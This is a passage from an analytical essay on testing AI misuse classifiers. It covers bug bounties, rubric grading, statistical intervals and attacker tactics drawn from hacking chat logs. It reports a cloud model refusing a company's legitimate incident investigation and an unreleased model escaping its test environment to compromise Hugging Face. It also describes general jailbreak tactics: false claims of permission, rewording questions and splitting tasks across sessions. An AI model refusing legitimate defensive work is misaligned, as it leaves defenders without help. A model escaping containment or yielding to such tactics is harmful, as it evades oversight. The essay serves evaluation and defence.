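The essay's main example is a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

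This is one case, and Bianco's account doesn't show whether a classifier or the model's own refusal training was responsible. If the model itself refused, changing a classifier's threshold won't fix the problem. But a low average false-alarm rate isn't a good reason to dismiss the complaint. If security workers send 0.5% of a service's traffic and receive all of its false alarms, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% means that the service wrongly refuses one in ten of their requests.

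Bianco also argues that the safeguards do little to stop attackers, who can use open-weight models with fewer restrictions. This argument is weaker the further those models lag behind. Bianco believes they have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If that is right, the classifiers on Fable 5 keep a valuable capability from attackers, and also from defenders who have no other access to it.

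Verified access is meant to solve this problem by letting the developer use information that isn't in the request, such as whether a question about a software flaw comes from a hospital's security team. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

If only a small group of verified organisations has access, someone has to verify each one, and anyone who steals an account gets the same access as its owner. The restriction also excludes most people with a legitimate need, including freelancers and security teams at ordinary companies. A developer can widen the group, but each addition makes the checks harder and gives thieves another account to steal.

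For defenders without special access, Bianco recommends recording how often a model refuses their work and keeping another model ready for emergencies.

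## Judging a classifier by red teaming

In red teaming, people attack a system and report what works. A red-teamer can study the defence and adapt the attack to it, while held-out automated tests cover only attacks already written. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red teaming because a team that relies only on synthetic tests may tune its classifier to a limited set of cases.

Red-teaming results are harder to interpret than a score on a test set, because the number of successful attacks depends on the classifier but also on who took part, how long they tried, what the organisers paid for and how they graded the answers.

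### How the first bounty worked

Anthropic ran its first bug bounty for constitutional classifiers over two months on HackerOne, a security-testing platform. Sharma and colleagues chose 405 of 800 applicants based on their available time, experience and ethics. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

The participants received ten forbidden questions about weapons and a description of the system's architecture. They had to find one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

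That feedback made the task easier than a real attack. Someone who wants to build a weapon has no grader, and can check an answer only by following it. In other ways the participants had less to work with than a serious attacker. Anthropic paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, and a government could spend far more than that. (The estimate of hours is rough. The researchers worked it out from usage logs and 69 participants' own reports, and their 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417.)

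The result also depends on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. The same classifiers might have looked much worse if all ten questions had been like the easiest one. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

### Grading against an unguarded model

Someone has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to count. Sharma and colleagues did this with rubrics:

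1. A helpful-only model answers the forbidden question, which shows what the model would say without safeguards.
2. Another model lists the key information that these answers commonly contain. This list is the rubric.
3. A grading model counts how many items on the rubric appear in the red-teamer's answer.
4. The answer passes if it scores at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer.

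The threshold is relative because even an unguarded model doesn't usually cover the whole rubric. Suppose the bakery writes a ten-item rubric for its ginger biscuit recipe, and an unguarded assistant covers eight items on average. An answer must then cover four items to pass.

Suppose a customer asks for a long essay on biscuits in general. The essay mentions creaming the butter with the sugar, chilling the dough, baking until the edges brown and cooling on a rack. If the rubric lists all these steps, the essay passes, although it contains nothing about the ginger.

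According to Sharma and colleagues, most of the best reports in the bounty succeeded by rewording the questions until they were nearly harmless, or by drawing out answers so long that they matched the rubric through volume. The researchers found that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than an unguarded model's answers. They concluded that the grading, not the classifiers, was the weakest part of the system.

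This is plausible, but the people who built the classifiers also decided that many of the successes against them were not meaningful. The payment rules also limit what we can infer. Once a simple trick had earned the reward, a participant had little reason to look for a more dangerous attack, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced one.

Graders can also miss real successes. In a later public test, Anthropic found that its grading model had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader with fixes would have changed 0.26% of all results.

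Running the same attacks on a model without safeguards shows how many could have worked. When Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the bounty prompts, the helpful-only model gave a passing answer to only about 16%. The researchers suspect that the participants' rewording had often changed the meaning of the question. Most of the prompts would therefore have failed against any system, so blocking them doesn't show that the safeguards work. The 0.5% that got past both classifiers should be compared with this 16%, which means that the safeguards stopped roughly 97% of the attacks that could have worked.

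### Results of the first bounty

Participants submitted 113 reports. The organisers set aside 28, mostly because they were invalid or attacked the wrong subject, and scored the other 85.

No report contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, but nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports combined.

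The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. A universal jailbreak matters most to a novice, but an attacker with some training may need only one missing step, and anyone can combine several partial jailbreaks. Later programs partly met this objection by also counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which have to work on only six of the eight questions.

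### How many universal jailbreaks testers have found

The first bounty found no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic wrote in its 2026 account of the next generation of classifiers that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one.

Anthropic is almost certainly referring to a different test. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a newer version of the classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak "borderline" because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer. The company paid the four winners $55,000.

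Cunningham and colleagues then tested four more systems, with these results:

| System | Amount of testing | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, first bounty | About 4,720 hours | None |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, public demo | About 3,700 hours | One, and one borderline |
| Rebuilt separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 attempts | Four |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 attempts | One |
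| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 attempts | None in the bounty, at full detail; outside experts found some |
| Production system, with a probe first | 198,000 attempts | None |

The entries don't all use the same standard. For most of the systems, a jailbreak counts as universal if it answers every question at half the detail of an unguarded model. For the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues say only that no attack in the bounty answered all eight questions at a *similar* level of detail to an unguarded model. An attack could still have answered all eight at half the detail.

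Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours the outside experts needed to break the cascade. Bounty participants had made over half a million attempts by then, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak was weak evidence that none existed.

Anthropic claimed in early 2026 that nobody had found one for the production system. Zhu and colleagues reported their automated attack on the company's exchange classifier after that.

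### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues compare their systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. The production system had the lowest rate, with one such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but a single event leaves the true rate very uncertain.

If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the probability of finding exactly *k* is

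$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

A 95% interval contains the values of μ that make the observed count reasonably unsurprising. For a count of one, the upper end is the value at which finding one or none has a probability of only 2.5%:

$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad\mu\approx5.57$$

The lower end is about 0.025, the value at which the probability of finding one or more is 2.5%. Dividing both ends by 198,000 gives a range of roughly 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, or 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, the unit Cunningham and colleagues use. The same method gives the other intervals in this table.

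| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The production system's interval covers most of the oldest design's. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are the same, so a direct comparison is better. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined attempts. If both had the same true rate, the production system would have had one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time, so its lower observed rate could be due to chance.

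The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. Testers found four in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, they would find none in 198,000 attempts about a third of the time.

Pooling the three newer systems, which all use exchange classifiers, gives a firmer result. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, a result this good would occur only about 4% of the time. This is fair support for the newer designs being better as a group, but the data isn't enough to rank them. For the production system's interval not to overlap the oldest system's, it would have needed only one vulnerability in about 560,000 attempts.

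All of these calculations overstate certainty because attempts aren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and one unusually skilled participant can change a program's result.

The programs also changed between systems. For the cascade and the production system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. They stopped charging participants' credits for attempts. They raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions.

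These changes could bias the comparison in either direction. Sample rubrics should help people find vulnerabilities faster. Free attempts may encourage people to send more low-quality prompts, which would lower the rate per attempt without any improvement in the classifier. Smaller rewards for partial attacks may lead people to report fewer attacks that answer six or seven questions, which also count as high-risk vulnerabilities. The guarded models also differed.

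Cunningham and colleagues also note that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. This comparison favours any system with few vulnerabilities. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries will take about 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery will take 30. The production system could therefore have had the longest minimum time even if each discovery was no harder to make than in the other systems.

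### The 50-step model

Partial protection might still be enough to stop a novice if the project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker must succeed at every one of *N* steps.

They assume that someone with a fully detailed answer completes a step 95% of the time, and someone with half the detail completes it 50% of the time. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the rest. The chance of completing one step with the guarded model is then

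$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

For 50 steps, the chances of success without and with the safeguards are

$$0.95^{50}\approx7.7\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.77^{50}\approx0.0002\%$$

The safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 36,000, close to the five orders of magnitude that Sharma and colleagues report. They call the model illustrative and say the 60% is a generous estimate of an attacker's abilities.

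The size of the reduction depends almost entirely on two assumptions. One is that the attacker gets only one try at each step. If the attacker can notice a failure and try again independently, the chance of completing a step within *r* tries rises to 1 − 0.23ʳ. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can recover from some errors by asking more questions.

The other assumption is that jailbreaking succeeds or fails independently at each step. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question. Suppose instead that the attacker has a 60% chance of finding a jailbreak that gives full detail at every step, and otherwise gets half detail at every step. The table compares these versions of the model.

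| Assumption | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each step, independent steps | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000 times |
| Two tries at each step | 88% | 6.6% | 13 times |
| Three tries at each step | 99% | 54% | 1.8 times |
| One try, with a 60% chance of a jailbreak that works throughout | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7 times |

The last three rows aren't predictions either. Retrying can be difficult or dangerous, because a novice may not notice a failed step until much later, and a failure may use up scarce materials or injure someone. Even so, the reduction falls from a factor of 36,000 to less than two without any change in the classifier. A company that bases its argument on the number of steps needs evidence about retries and about how often a jailbreak that works on one question also works on the next. Red-teaming reports already contain evidence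 about how often jailbreaks carry over, because each report shows the results of trying the same strategy on several questions.

### Outside testers and adaptive attacks

A company that runs its own bounty chooses the questions, the rewards and the definition of success, so outside tests are a valuable check. Sharma and colleagues thank Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute for testing their prototypes. Cunningham and colleagues thank the same institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI. Neither paper separately reports how many hours these testers spent or what they found. The experts who broke the cascade may have belonged to one of these groups, but Cunningham and colleagues don't identify them.

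This is a serious gap in the public record, because the one known result from experts outside the bounty contradicts the impression the bounty gave. Knowing how long each team worked, what access it had and whether it found a universal jailbreak would help a developer decide whether to trust a classifier. Publishing these details needn't reveal how any attack works.

Nasr and others (2025) argue for adaptive testing, in which attackers keep changing their methods in response to the defence. Even letting the attacker continue a conversation can change the result. Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When the attacker had one message, success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% across the models. With several messages, they ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%, and the models ranked in a different order. Cisco was testing models, not their classifiers, but classifier rankings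 could change in the same way, so a developer who compares two classifiers using only single messages could pick the wrong one.

### What real attackers do

Red-teamers look for clever attacks because they are rewarded for getting past strong defences, while criminals only need something that works. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, analyses prompt histories and other files left behind by people using AI for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. It reports no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the users claimed to have permission and the model complied.

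Some users claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, or described the work as a security exercise. Others split a task across several sessions. The safeguards that responded often did so too late. One model started to object to a man's attack software only after it had written the basic version. Another user switched to an uncensored model when the first one refused.

The logs cover a biased sample of attackers. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed them online by accident. Careful attackers are less likely to make that mistake, and they may also use more elaborate jailbreaks. The logs also come from cybercrime, where permission can turn an attack into legitimate work. A false claim of permission should be less useful to someone asking how to make a nerve agent, because hardly anyone could have a good reason to ask a public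 chat service for that.

The logs also don't show that sophisticated attacks are unimportant. Attackers have no reason to use a cipher while a plain lie works, but they may learn to use one if developers block the simpler attack.

For a cyber classifier, though, the finding shows that the usual tests are incomplete. A classifier could score well on a test set of ciphers, rare languages and disguised answers and still miss the most common form of real misuse. Testers should include plain requests with false claims of permission, and matching requests from people who really have it. If the two are worded identically, there is a context gap, and the developer needs verified access or account history to tell them apart.

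### The release pause of November 2026

A company also has to decide how good a red-teaming result must be before it releases a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

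*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

This admission comes from the company that has published the most encouraging results on these classifiers and goes against its interests, so it is more credible than a claim of success would be. It also fits how the risk changes as the guarded model gets stronger, since each miss becomes more damaging and the ability gap between the model and its classifier can widen.

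Amodei doesn't say in his explanation which tests the classifiers failed or what result would end the pause. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the problem was a particular attack class, too many false alarms or a general lack of robustness. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators may be better able to check the standard, if they can also publish what they find.
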